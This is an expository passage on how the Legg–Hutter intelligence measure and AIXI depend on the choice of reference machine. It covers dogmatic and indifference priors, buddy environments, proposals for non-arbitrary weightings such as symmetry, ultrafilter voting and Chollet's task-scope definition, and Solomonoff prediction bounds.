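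The mixed environment equivalent to Υ begins with a random draw. A recording does badly there because the right actions depend on the result. But the rigged machine makes that result nearly certain whenever the draw selects anything.

### The mixing lemma and the indifference prior

Leike and Hutter later showed how much damage a bad choice of machine can do. Their version of the measure gives scores between 0 and 1, and their argument starts from a lemma about mixing. If you scale down all the weights of any universal prior by the same factor and give some or all of the freed weight to a single computable environment, the result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment still has some weight.

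They give an example with two actions. The first action decides everything, because one choice leads to a reward of 1 forever, which they call heaven, and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. Suppose this environment has a weight of 0.999 and the original prior has the remaining 0.001. An agent that makes the right first choice scores above 0.999, and one that makes the wrong choice scores below 0.001. No agent that acts without using chance can score anything in between. (A single environment can have a weight above 1/2 because Leike and Hutter's priors don't have to use only the shortest program. Many programs can simulate the same environment, and one can add up their weights.)

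Leike and Hutter's first bad prior is for an agent with a limited lifetime, meaning that it cares only about its first m rounds. Suppose the agent has two buttons, left and right. They take an ordinary machine and require each program to begin with m extra bits, which act as a key. The machine swaps the buttons in round k if the kth bit of the key is 1. All keys have the same length, so they have the same weight.

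For an agent that lives for two rounds, the keys are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If it presses left twice, the keys turn this into left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. If it presses right and then left, the keys produce the same four sequences in a different order. The agent should therefore expect the same observations and rewards whatever it does. Learning that the buttons were swapped in the first round wouldn't help, because the second bit of the key is independent of the first.

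Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior. On this machine all policies get the same score, so they all tie for the highest, and AIXI could do anything, depending on how it breaks ties.

They consider this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer and the machine stays the same, the result no longer holds.

### The dogmatic prior

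The second bad prior also affects agents that care about the whole future. It depends on a chosen policy, called the dogma, which can be any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture of environments until the agent departs from the dogma. From then on, the agent's reward is 0. They then combine this environment, with weight 1/2, and the original mixture, with weight ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. By the mixing lemma, the result is still a universal prior.

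If ε is 0.1, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the threatening environment, or about 91% to 9%. Suppose the agent expects an average future reward of 0.2 under the original mixture if it follows the dogma. The threatening environment behaves identically to the mixture as long as the agent obeys, so the expected reward for obeying is still 0.2. If the agent disobeys, it has a 91% chance of getting nothing and a 9% chance of getting at most 1, so its expected reward is at most about 0.09. A reward maximiser will therefore obey.

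The agent will also keep obeying. While it does, the threatening environment and the original mixture predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change the odds of 10 to 1. Only disobeying would test the threat, and that isn't worth the risk unless the expected reward from obeying falls to about ε or lower, when, as Leike and Hutter say, the agent "does not have much to lose".

This can keep the agent following a bad policy even when the threat is false. If the dogma is to play the first in a row of slot machines, the agent will keep playing it as long as it pays something on average and ε is small enough, even if the next machine pays ten times as much. In another example, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows the dogma and does worse than random guessing.

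Because ε can be arbitrarily small and rewards in the distant future hardly count, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can be made to imitate any computable policy. For any such policy, some universal prior gives AIXI nearly the same total reward as the policy in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, this holds for any deterministic policy, computable or not.

### Scores near the bottom and scores near the top

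Three results about intelligence scores follow. The first is that some versions of AIXI score very badly. A large enough look-up table of the actions of a reward-minimising AIXI scores almost as low as that agent does. The table is computable, so it can serve as a dogma. An AIXI built with that dogma plans perfectly according to its own prior, but its score on the original measure can be made as close to the minimum as one likes.

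The second result keeps AIXI fixed and changes the measure. The new measure gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI scores at most 0.01 on this measure, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

The third result is that any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum. If the dogma is to do nothing, AIXI with the dogmatic prior gets the top score on the measure that uses the same prior. This AIXI follows the dogma almost exactly, so an agent that does nothing scores almost as high. The top score on such a measure may be low, but the mixing lemma can also make it high. If an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing has a weight of 0.99, the idle agent scores at least 0.99.

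Leike (2016) concludes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Hutter reached nearly the same view in his paper with Leike, which describes AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of reference machine.

### Comparing agents without weights

One way to avoid choosing a machine would be to compare agents by Pareto optimality, which doesn't weight environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal prior it uses, so this merit seemed not to depend on the machine.

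Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose a chess grandmaster never does worse than a beginner in any environment and sometimes does better. The two must act differently at some point, or they would get the same rewards. Take the first history after which they do, and imagine an environment that reproduces it, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next move is the beginner's and 0 forever otherwise. The beginner does better than the grandmaster in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable because a program only has to store one finite history and one move. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments" because they protect a policy from its rivals. Leike's thesis extends the proof to policies that involve chance.

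Together, the buddy environment and the mixing lemma show that no ranking of two deterministic agents holds on every reference machine, provided the agents differ after some history both could reach and later rewards still count. A machine that gives nearly all the weight to one agent's buddy environment ranks that agent higher, and one that gives it to the other's reverses the order. Legg and Hutter ranked a simple learner above Deep Blue, for example, but some reference machine ranks Deep Blue above the simple learner.

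### How strange the bad machines are

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such machines are unnatural, but they also calculate how far each one is from an ordinary machine, measured by the length of the emulator needed in each direction. In the table, K(U) is the complexity of the ordinary machine, and each entry is an upper limit that leaves out fixed constants.

| | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
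|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + complexity of the lifetime m | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + complexity of the dogma + complexity of ε | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

If an agent lives for a million rounds, an ordinary program may need a million extra bits on the indifference machine, so anyone who required short emulators would reject that machine. But on the dogmatic machine, an ordinary program needs only 10 extra bits if ε is 0.001, and 2 if ε is 0.25.

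Two bits are sometimes enough to make AIXI do nothing. On a symmetric prior, an agent that does nothing expects a score of about 1/2 at the start. With ε at 0.25, the threatening environment has a probability of 80% and the original mixture 20%, so doing anything else is worth at most 0.2. AIXI will therefore start by doing nothing and continue until its expected score falls to about 0.25.

Reference machines that impose more perverse dogmas need longer emulators. To make AIXI imitate its reward-minimising twin, ε has to be smaller than the poor rewards that the twin expects, and the look-up table may take an enormous number of bits to describe. Requiring short emulators in both directions would exclude these dogmas but could still allow simple ones, such as doing nothing. As Leike and Hutter point out, somebody would also still have to choose the machine against which the others are measured.

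### Why prediction survives a change of machine

Changing the machine does much less harm to a system that only predicts. Suppose a forecaster assigns weights to many computable bit sequences and always predicts whichever next bit has more weight behind it. Each mistake lets it discard every sequence that agreed with its prediction, and those sequences hold at least half of the remaining weight. If the true sequence has a weight of 1 in 1,024, the forecaster can make at most 10 mistakes, because an eleventh would leave less weight than the true sequence has. If a worse machine adds 10 bits to the true sequence's complexity, the limit rises from 10 mistakes to 20.

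Solomonoff induction, the predictive half of AIXI, has a similar guarantee. When it predicts a computable sequence, its number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of mistakes, however long the sequence is. After those mistakes, a forecaster with a poor prior does as well as one with a good prior.

A forecaster can recover from a bad prior because it sees the next bit whatever it predicts, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI does learn to predict the value of the policy it follows. If it always plays the first of two slot machines, it learns exactly what that machine pays but never what the second one pays. Ten bits of bad prior cause a forecaster to make at most ten extra mistakes, but they can make an agent lose most of the reward it could have had.

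The same difficulty affects a theorem that seemed to show that a high Υ is meaningful. Hutter proved that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in every environment of a class if some single policy's does. Leike and Hutter note that no policy meets this condition for the class of all computable environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also says that AIXI may never converge to acting optimally if its universal prior is bad.

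One remedy is to make the agent explore more. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by how probable it currently thinks each one is, acts for a while as if it were certain to be in that environment, and then picks again. If it put the odds at 10 to 1 that the threat was real, it would ignore the threat about one time in eleven and soon discover that it was false. Leike proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the best policy, so it meets a standard of optimality that doesn't depend on the reference machine.

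But an agent can meet this standard however badly it does in any finite number of early rounds, and those rounds contain nearly all the reward that counts towards Υ. The standard also compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. If the threat is real and Thompson sampling ignores it, the agent gets 0 forever. The best policy from that point on would also get 0, so the agent counts as optimal. The standard therefore can't provide the scale of intelligence levels that the orthogonality thesis requires.

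### Any level of intelligence, on which machine?

If a "level of intelligence" in the orthogonality thesis means a value of Υ, a policy has a level only relative to a reference machine. The thesis could then be a claim about every reference machine, at least one, or a particular one.

The claim about every machine is false, because the paperclip agent scores zero on symmetric machines. The claim about some machine is true for any goal that a computable policy can serve, but by the same standard an agent that does nothing is also intelligent. The claim about one particular machine is true or false depending on the machine, so someone could prove or refute the thesis by choosing which one to use. On Hibbard's machine, the best paperclip maker gets almost the top score if the favoured environment is the paperclip workshop, and almost the lowest if that environment rewards destroying paperclips.

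The own-goal version does better because its proof that there is an agent at every level from 0 to 1 works on any reference machine that gives a mixture of environments in which the agent's choices affect its goal. The level a given policy reaches still depends on the machine. For example, if the goal is to make paperclips, the policy of always pressing the left button scores close to 1 when the mixture makes it nearly certain that only the left button makes them, and close to 0 when only the right button is nearly certain to.

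Scoring the agent only in its actual environment would avoid the mixture, but it would count luck as intelligence. In Legg and Hutter's game with the $10 notes, the player who survived because they missed the pattern would score higher than the one who noticed it.

Bostrom doesn't rely on Υ, but his own definition of intelligence refers to skill "in general". Two agents may be skilled at different things, so to say which has more skill in general, one has to weight the things they can do. The choice of weights hardly matters in ordinary cases. A person is better than a beetle at nearly everything anyone would think of testing, so any weights people would seriously propose give the same answer. Legg and Hutter appeal to cases like this in defending their measure.

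### The reply from 2007

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They pointed to the invariance theorem and also suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. They expected that switching between simple reference machines would have only a minor effect for highly intelligent machines that cope with a wide range of environments. They also thought the ranking of their simple learners was "not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine".

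The argument about capable agents is partly right. An agent that got at least 90% of the best possible reward in every environment would get at least 90% of the top score on every machine, however the machine weighted the environments. But no agent can do this. In one environment, pressing left first leads to heaven and pressing right first leads to hell, and in another the outcomes are swapped. An agent can't know which of the two it is in before its first press, so even the most capable agent does badly in one of them. Changing machines has little effect if environments like these have little weight, but the machine determines their weight. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machines give them a lot, and a simple dogma makes a machine only a little more complicated. Nobody has shown whether the simplest machines contain such traps.

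Legg and Veness say that a very powerful agent like AIXI will score highly on any reference machine, provided that it can train on sample environments before the test. This is a good answer to the rigged measures, because an agent that had practised on the measure that sends AIXI's usual first action to hell would start with a different action. But training changes AIXI's policy, and Υ as Legg and Hutter define it scores a policy from its first round. For less powerful agents, Legg and Veness say that the choice of machine is important.

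A simple machine doesn't make the weights neutral either. Legg and Veness expect a simple machine to emphasise small mathematical and logical problems, like those in some IQ tests, because short programs produce such problems. Almost 40% of the BF programs they sampled had ten symbols or fewer, and one would expect a language's peculiarities to matter most in programs that short.

Their AIQ test gives the reply some support. Besides the changes to the tape and the outputs, they enlarged the observations and raised the limit on computing time, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. But these were minor changes to one machine. They call the machine's influence "perhaps the most worrying potential problem" with universal intelligence, and say they have provided only one data point in its defence. They take some comfort in BF being the first and only machine they tried, which makes it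 less likely that they happened on an unusually favourable one.

Legg and Veness also describe a result that counts against the reply. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a simple Q-learning program in small environments with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. People did no better than the program. The environments didn't come from a universal reference machine, so this was not a direct test of Υ. Legg and Veness suspect that people lost their advantage because the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. If they are right, the choice of environments was enough to erase people's advantage over a simple program.

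## Attempts to find a non-arbitrary weighting

Weighting all environments equally avoids favouring some over others, but the No Free Lunch theorem suggests that equal weights can erase the differences between agents. Hibbard adapted universal intelligence (Υ) to finite state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states, and proved a No Free Lunch result for that version. He took it as a reason to look for a less abstract measure.

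Unequal weights give an agent something to learn, but they also favour the goals rewarded in the environments with more weight. Ideally, the weights would be unequal without anyone having to choose them.

### The simplest machine

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, which requires a way to measure that complexity. One way is to count the machine's parts. A Turing machine follows a table with an entry for each combination of internal state and tape symbol, so the limit could apply to the number of states and symbols. But designers can reduce one by increasing the other. Among the smallest known universal machines, one has six states and four symbols and another has four states and six symbols, so both tables have 24 entries. Counting entries doesn't determine which of them to use, and some other models of computation have no states or tape.

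Even if one machine were clearly the smallest, somebody would have to decide which of its outputs stand for observations and which for rewards. Using such a tiny machine would also make goals about physical objects almost irrelevant compared with simple abstract goals. Suppose that an environment that rewards the agent for repeating its last action takes 20 bits to describe, and a paperclip workshop, with its wire and bending machine, takes 200. The first environment then has more than 10^54 times the weight of the second.

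Hibbard showed that Υ can be unbiased only if the machine is constrained in some way, but it is hard to find a constraint that is sufficient. One could require every program to be at least 1,000 bits long, so that no single program had much weight. But adding the same 1,000 bits of padding to every program would make a machine rigged to favour the paperclip workshop meet this rule, while shrinking all the weights equally and leaving the ranking of agents unchanged. Leike and Hutter's indifference machine, on which all agents tie, also meets the rule if the agent lives for 1,000 rounds.

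Another approach is to accept only machines with short emulators to and from a standard machine, but the standard must still be chosen. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) tried to do without one. His idea was that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so a computer could be rated by how easily others emulate it. In his process, a universal computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. If the program emulates another universal computer, the process moves to that computer and continues from there. If the share of time spent on each computer settled to a fixed value, that share would measure how natural the computer is.

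With three computers, the process does settle. Suppose A and B can each emulate the other with 2 bits, so the process moves between them with probability 1/4. Computer C can also emulate A or B with 2 bits, but A and B need 5 bits to emulate C, so the process moves from either of them to C with probability 1/32. In the long run, the process spends 8/17 of its time on A, 8/17 on B and 1/17 (about 6%) on C.

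Müller proved that no such fixed distribution exists on the set of all computers. A simpler process shows how a fixed distribution can fail to exist. If someone walks along an endless row of houses, tossing a coin at each door to decide whether to go left or right, the chance of finding her at any particular house shrinks towards zero. Müller gives his result a physical interpretation, which he takes to suggest that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail too.

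He adds that restricting the process to some subclass of computers might sometimes remove part of the dependence. But the result then depends on the subclass. If the set contained sixteen computers like C instead of one, together they would have half the total share, although each would be as hard to emulate as before.

If Müller's distribution had existed, it would have been non-arbitrary but not neutral between goals, because it would have given more weight to goals that most computers can encode briefly.

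### Symmetry as a rule for choosing machines

Leike and Hutter asked what properties a reference machine ought to have. Alexander and colleagues point out that this is the same as asking which properties of a programming language are desirable in themselves, rather than matters of taste such as whether white space matters. They propose symmetry between rewards and punishments, which gives a score of zero to every agent that would act the same if the two were swapped.

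The rule excludes many machines, including any on which an agent can score well while ignoring reward. But it doesn't determine how much weight paperclip environments get compared with chess. For example, a machine might give a weight of 0.4 to a paperclip workshop, 0.4 to its mirror image with the rewards reversed, and 0.1 each to a game of chess and its mirror image. One agent earns 1 in the ordinary workshop, 0.5 in the mirror workshop (because it has to find out which one it is in), and nothing at either kind of chess. Another earns 1 at ordinary chess, 0.5 at mirror chess, and nothing in the workshops.

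| | Workshops 0.4 each, chess 0.1 each | Workshops 0.1 each, chess 0.4 each |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that learns only workshops | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Agent that learns only chess | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Agent that ignores reward | 0 | 0 |

Both weightings are symmetric, yet they rank the two learners in opposite orders. Alexander and Hutter's construction can make any universal machine symmetric, so a machine rigged to favour one environment has a symmetric counterpart that favours both that environment and its mirror image.

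Adding more symmetries would narrow the choice further. It seems unfair that an agent should score better for pressing left than for pressing right, since the labels are only a convention. A machine can remove that bias by swapping the buttons for the whole interaction in half of its environments, and an agent can still learn which button is which. But if the buttons may be swapped independently in every round, as in the indifference machine, there is nothing left to learn. Symmetries can therefore remove either the bias or the whole scale, depending on which ones are imposed, and there is no general principle for deciding where to stop.

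### Results that hold for every weighting

Alexander and colleagues prove theorems that don't depend on finding the right weights. They define a weighted intelligence measure as any weighted sum of an agent's expected total rewards across computable environments, with nonnegative weights. Υ is one such measure, but the weights don't have to come from program lengths or any reference machine.

On every measure of this kind, a mixture of two agents scores the average of their scores, weighted by how likely the mixture is to act as each one. Alexander and colleagues use this to show that an agent gains nothing from true randomness. Suppose an agent presses left with probability 0.5 in some situation. It is an even mixture of two variants that press left with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, so if the variants score 0.34 and 0.30, the original scores 0.32. It can't score higher than both. Any agent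 that scores strictly higher than all the agents close to it must therefore act deterministically in every situation it could reach. They remark that this makes expensive random number generators based on quantum mechanics unnecessary.

Consider the group of agents that press left in the first round with a probability of exactly one half. Because of the same averaging, no environment can reward exactly this group the most, and no choice of weights can put exactly this group at the top of the scale. Suppose some environment gave every agent in the group more reward than any agent outside it. The agent that always presses left and the agent that always presses right would then both get less than every agent in the group. But an even mixture of those two belongs to the group and gets the average of their rewards, which is a contradiction.

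These theorems hold for all weights, so they also hold for a measure that gives all its weight to a single game of chess. They describe how scores combine but do not determine which of two agents is more intelligent. Alexander expected something like this in 2019, when he wrote that a theorem about Υ would either depend on the particular choices in its definition or "surely be weak". No ranking of two different agents could hold for every weighting, because each agent has its buddy environments.

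### Letting the environments vote

Alexander's own proposal, from 2019, compares agents through an imagined election instead of weighting environments. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or declares a tie, and the size of the lead doesn't matter. He defends this by noting that every environment has an equivalent one with all the rewards multiplied by 10,000, so the size of a reward carries little information.

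Majority voting among environments can fail to rank agents consistently. Suppose one environment ranks three agents A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no agent is the most intelligent. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, any voting method that always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two candidates only by how voters rank those two must follow one particular voter, a dictator. If the voters are environments, the dictator would be a single test of intelligence, which Alexander had shown to be inadequate.

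Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that methods without a dictator exist if there are infinitely many voters. Each method corresponds to an ultrafilter, which is a collection of winning blocs that obeys four rules:

- The empty bloc doesn't win.
- A winning bloc still wins if more voters join it.
- The voters who belong to both of two winning blocs are themselves a winning bloc.
- For any bloc, either it wins or everyone outside it wins.

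Alexander calls agent A more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A earns more reward form a winning bloc. The third rule prevents the cycle in the example. If the environments in which A earns more than B form a winning bloc, and so do those in which B earns more than C, then the environments that belong to both blocs also form a winning bloc, and A earns more than C in all of them.

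In a dictatorship, a single environment forms a winning bloc. Logicians call an ultrafilter free if no single environment does. By the fourth rule, removing any one environment from the full list then leaves a winning bloc, and applying the third rule repeatedly shows that the same is true of removing any finite set. An agent's results in the first billion environments on the list therefore make no difference to its rank. Alexander criticises Υ for the opposite bias, since nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits but those below 100 almost entirely determine the score. His own comparison removes that bias, but no test that people could run would affect its result.

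In return, Alexander's method obeys some rules that weighted sums can break. One is that if each member of one team is more intelligent than its counterpart in another, the first team is also more intelligent. Suppose a weighted sum puts half the weight on environments that begin with an even number and half on those that begin with an odd number. Agent A earns 0.4 in the even ones and 1 in the odd ones, agent B does the reverse, and agents C and D both earn 0.5 everywhere. A and B each score 0.7, which beats C and D. But a team that acts as A when the first number is even and as B when it is odd scores 0.4, while the corresponding team of C and D scores 0.5.

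Either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning bloc, and the other half then has no influence on the ranking. Alexander proves that a team that uses one member in the even environments and another in the odd ones is always exactly as intelligent as one of them. If A were brilliant in the even environments and useless in the odd ones, and B the reverse, a program that combined them would be brilliant everywhere but rank only as high as the better of the two.

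The ultrafilter method also can't be neutral between goals. Either the environments that reward paperclips determine every comparison on their own, or the environments that don't reward them do. On a symmetric reference machine, an agent that always presses left and one that always presses right both score zero on Υ, because their gains and losses cancel. An ultrafilter can't do this, so it must rank one agent above the other, or rank them equal based only on environments where they happen to earn the same reward.

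The choice of ultrafilter matters as much as the choice of reference machine does for Υ. Any infinite set of environments belongs to some free ultrafilter, and under that ultrafilter an agent outranks any rival that it beats throughout the set. An agent that does nothing could therefore outrank any rival that it beats in infinitely many environments. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but also, in a precise sense, that nobody can exhibit one, so nobody can say which one they are using.

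Alexander accepts that a definition of intelligence can't avoid certain choices, such as how much to value early rewards and how much risk to accept. He treats the ultrafilter as a single parameter that contains them all. To illustrate the choice about risk, he compares an agent with a version of it that stops playing once its total reward reaches a target. If environments never give negative rewards, stopping can't help. If they do, suppose both versions have reached a total of 1, and continuing would bring the total to 4 in one environment and −1 in another. Whether the cautious version is more intelligent then depends on one's attitude to risk. He suggests that different ultrafilters may measure different types of intelligence, and that scholars who say intelligence can't be defined deserve some vindication.

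### Ranking agents by the hardest test they pass

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard also objects that Υ gives easy environments more weight than difficult ones. He avoids weights by arranging sets of environments from easiest to most difficult and measuring an agent's intelligence by the position of the most difficult set it can pass. An agent that passes the seventh set but not the eighth has an intelligence of 7.

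But someone has to choose the order of the sets. If chess came before bridge, a program that could play only chess would rank above one that could play only bridge, and reversing the order would reverse the ranking. Ordering tests by computing time is one way to avoid relying on taste. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) discusses this version of Hibbard's idea, in which agents compete at predicting sequences against opponents who try to be unpredictable. An opponent with enough time can simulate the agent to learn its prediction and then do the opposite, so it is reasonable to measure an agent by how fast the running times of the opponents it defeats can grow.

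The paper separates this idea from Hibbard's way of measuring growth, which it calls "somewhat arbitrary", and surveys alternatives. But running times don't fall into a single order. Suppose one opponent takes n² steps in round n when n is even and 2ⁿ steps when n is odd, while another does the reverse. Each is far slower than the other infinitely often, so neither outgrows the other. Any scale that gives each opponent a number has to either rank one above the other by convention or treat them as equal.

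Like Υ, this measure gives a low rank to an agent that would rather make paperclips, because the game's only goal is to win at prediction.

### Choosing the machine on purpose

Ray Solomonoff, who devised the universal prior, looked for an objective reference machine but eventually decided that he didn't want one. He came to see the choice of machine as a way to include prior knowledge. A chemist could choose a machine on which the laws of chemistry have short programs, and her predictions about chemistry would improve sooner than those of someone without her knowledge. This makes sense for prediction, where a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes, but less sense for a scale of intelligence, where the examiner's background knowledge would determine which agents score well.

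The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has questioned whether Solomonoff induction needs simplicity at all. He argues that Solomonoff's predictor reliably converges on the truth because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class. Predictors that favor other hypotheses also do this, so the convergence doesn't show that simplicity is a guide to truth. Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing prior weights over that class, and calling the weights simplicity doesn't justify them. If he is right, Legg and Hutter can't use the success of Solomonoff induction to show that simpler environments deserve more weight in a measure of intelligence.

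Sunehag and Hutter, in *Intelligence as inference or forcing Occam on the world* (2014), agree that the choice of machine is arbitrary and propose that an agent should learn a suitable machine for its own environment. They treat Occam's razor as an instruction to find a machine on which good programs are short, rather than as a claim about the world. Suppose every good plan in a workshop includes the same 25-bit routine for bending wire. If the agent's machine gains a 5-bit instruction for that routine, a 40-bit plan becomes a 20-bit plan, which is about a million times more likely to come up when the agent types programs at random.

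This is a sensible way to build an agent, but it makes the weighting depend even more on goals. Programs are judged by whether they succeed at some task, so a machine learned in a paperclip workshop will suit making paperclips. Two agents that learned their machines in different places would have no common scale, so an examiner would have to choose a third machine to compare them.

Bennett (2022) also notes that AIXI's behaviour depends on the universal machine it runs on, and he claims that a different formal account of intelligence can avoid this. He proposes that, instead of the shortest hypothesis that fits the evidence, an agent choose the weakest, meaning the one that rules out the least. Weakness depends on what a hypothesis allows, so rewriting the hypothesis in fewer symbols doesn't change its weakness.

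Even so, counting what a hypothesis allows requires a list of possibilities. If the list for a die contains its six faces, "not a six" allows five possibilities and "a six" allows one. If the list records only whether the die shows a six, each allows one. The count therefore depends on the vocabulary used to describe the world, just as complexity depends on the reference machine. The proof that weak hypotheses generalise best also assumes that all the tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely, which is itself a weighting.

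### A stated range of tasks

Some of the trouble disappears if the measure leaves out environments with permanent consequences. Leike and Hutter mention one class in which a bad prior does no lasting harm, where the latest observation contains everything relevant about the agent's situation and the agent can always get from any situation to any other. An agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes will eventually act optimally in all of these environments, whatever weights it started with, because it can recover from any mistake. But, like the result for Thompson sampling, this concerns the long run, and a ranking would have to score the early rounds, where the weights still matter. The restriction also excludes environments in which the agent can die or machinery can break permanently.

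François Chollet gives up universality in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated scope of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and the difficulty of generalising. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 1,000 practice games and the other after 100,000, the first is more intelligent on this definition. Υ would differ between them only because of the reward the second program lost while learning.

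Chollet thinks a useful test for machines should be relative to people. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. They rely on knowledge he expects nearly everyone to have, such as that objects persist and how to count small numbers. A test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, then has to apply the same change to a new grid.

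Chollet's formula still requires choices, but most of them are explicit. It averages over the tasks in the scope and gives each task a value that he acknowledges is subjective. It also uses program length to express priors and the difficulty of generalising, so it still relies on a reference machine, though in a smaller role. Someone who replaced grid puzzles with wire-bending would get a different ranking, and could defend it only by explaining why wire-bending matters.

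In Chollet's framework, an intelligent system receives a task and produces a program to perform it. Such a system is close to a planner, so the orthogonality thesis holds for it as easily as for planners, but only within the scope of tasks the definition covers. The definition therefore can't support a claim about "more or less any" goal.

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had a public argument that depended on the same choice of scope. LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to people only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the No Free Lunch theorem forces any practical system to specialise to some degree,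 but called the brain general because a system with that kind of architecture could, like a Turing machine, in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

One of LeCun's arguments that human intelligence is not general relies on counting. A rule that sorts patterns of three black or white dots into two groups must give an answer for each of 8 patterns, so there are 2⁸, or 256, such rules. With a million dots, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 rules. A brain can store only a finite amount of information, so it can represent almost none of them. But this argument gives every rule equal weight, and nearly all of the rules are jumbles that nobody would need to learn. If rules with short descriptions count for more, people look much more general.

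Hassabis's sense of generality doesn't determine the weights either. Every universal machine, including the rigged ones on which doing nothing is nearly the most intelligent policy, can run every program, so they are all equally general in his sense. They differ only in which programs are short. For a learner with limited time, the corresponding difference is in which things it learns quickly, which is the kind of specialisation LeCun had in mind.

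## Definitions that leave goals out: prediction and world models

The definitions so far require either the agent's own goal or a weighting over goals chosen by someone else. A goal-free definition could avoid both by measuring only what an agent knows or how well it predicts.

### Solomonoff's predictor

The theoretical ideal for prediction is Solomonoff's predictor, the forecasting part of AIXI. Suppose someone chooses each bit of a program by tossing a coin, then runs the program on the reference machine. Let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the string x. After seeing x, the predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1.

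Suppose the predictor has received the bits 0101, and only two programs could have produced them. A 5-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 9-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the repeating program, and the predictor assigns a probability of about 94% to the next bit being 0. If a 0 appears, it rules out the longer program.

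The error at each step is 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the correct bit. In this example, the error is 0.06 if a 0 appears. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the standard guarantee. If a program of k bits produces the infinite sequence, the errors over all steps add up to at most k ln 2 (about 0.69k) plus a constant.

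In the proof, the probabilities that the predictor gives to the correct bits multiply to M(x), where x is the sequence seen so far. M(x) is always at least a fixed multiple of 2^(−k), because random coin tosses have that chance of producing the k-bit program. For any probability p, 1 − p is at most −ln p, so the sum of the errors is at most the sum of the −ln p terms, which is at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

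For a 100-bit program, the limit is about 69 plus the constant. A program of roughly that length could print 100 jumbled bits and then 0s forever. Nobody could be expected to do better than chance on the jumbled bits, and guessing them at chance gives a total error of about 50, so the guarantee is not far from the best possible. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise describes a limit set by the sequence's complexity as tight "in a sense".

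When chance is involved, the errors never stop. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and always guesses heads, will still be wrong on about 30% of tosses. But Solomonoff also proved that if a sequence comes from any computable probability rule, the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares this predictor with one that knows the rule. If the informed predictor makes finitely many errors, so does Solomonoff's. Otherwise, the number of extra errors Solomonoff's predictor makes grows no faster than the square root of the number the informed predictor makes.

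The guarantee is weaker if only part of a sequence follows a rule. In 00 11 00 00 11, every second bit copies the one before it, but the other bits can be arbitrary. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the predictor's errors on such predictable bits tend to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns the sum of these errors is infinite, though the sum of their squares is finite. A predictor can therefore learn a partial rule without the fixed limit on total error that the main theorem guarantees.

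These theorems hold for any reference machine, with only the constant changing, because a predictor receives the next bit whatever it guessed. But they describe an ideal predictor that no computer can run, so measuring real systems requires a test.

### The C-Test and compression

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo based the C-Test on the same theory. Its puzzles resemble the letter puzzles in IQ tests, but each has a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m, because each letter is three places after the last. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It interleaves a, z, y, x, which runs backwards through the alphabet, with a, c, e, which skips every other letter, so the next letter is g. Other questions leave a gap in the middle of a sequence.

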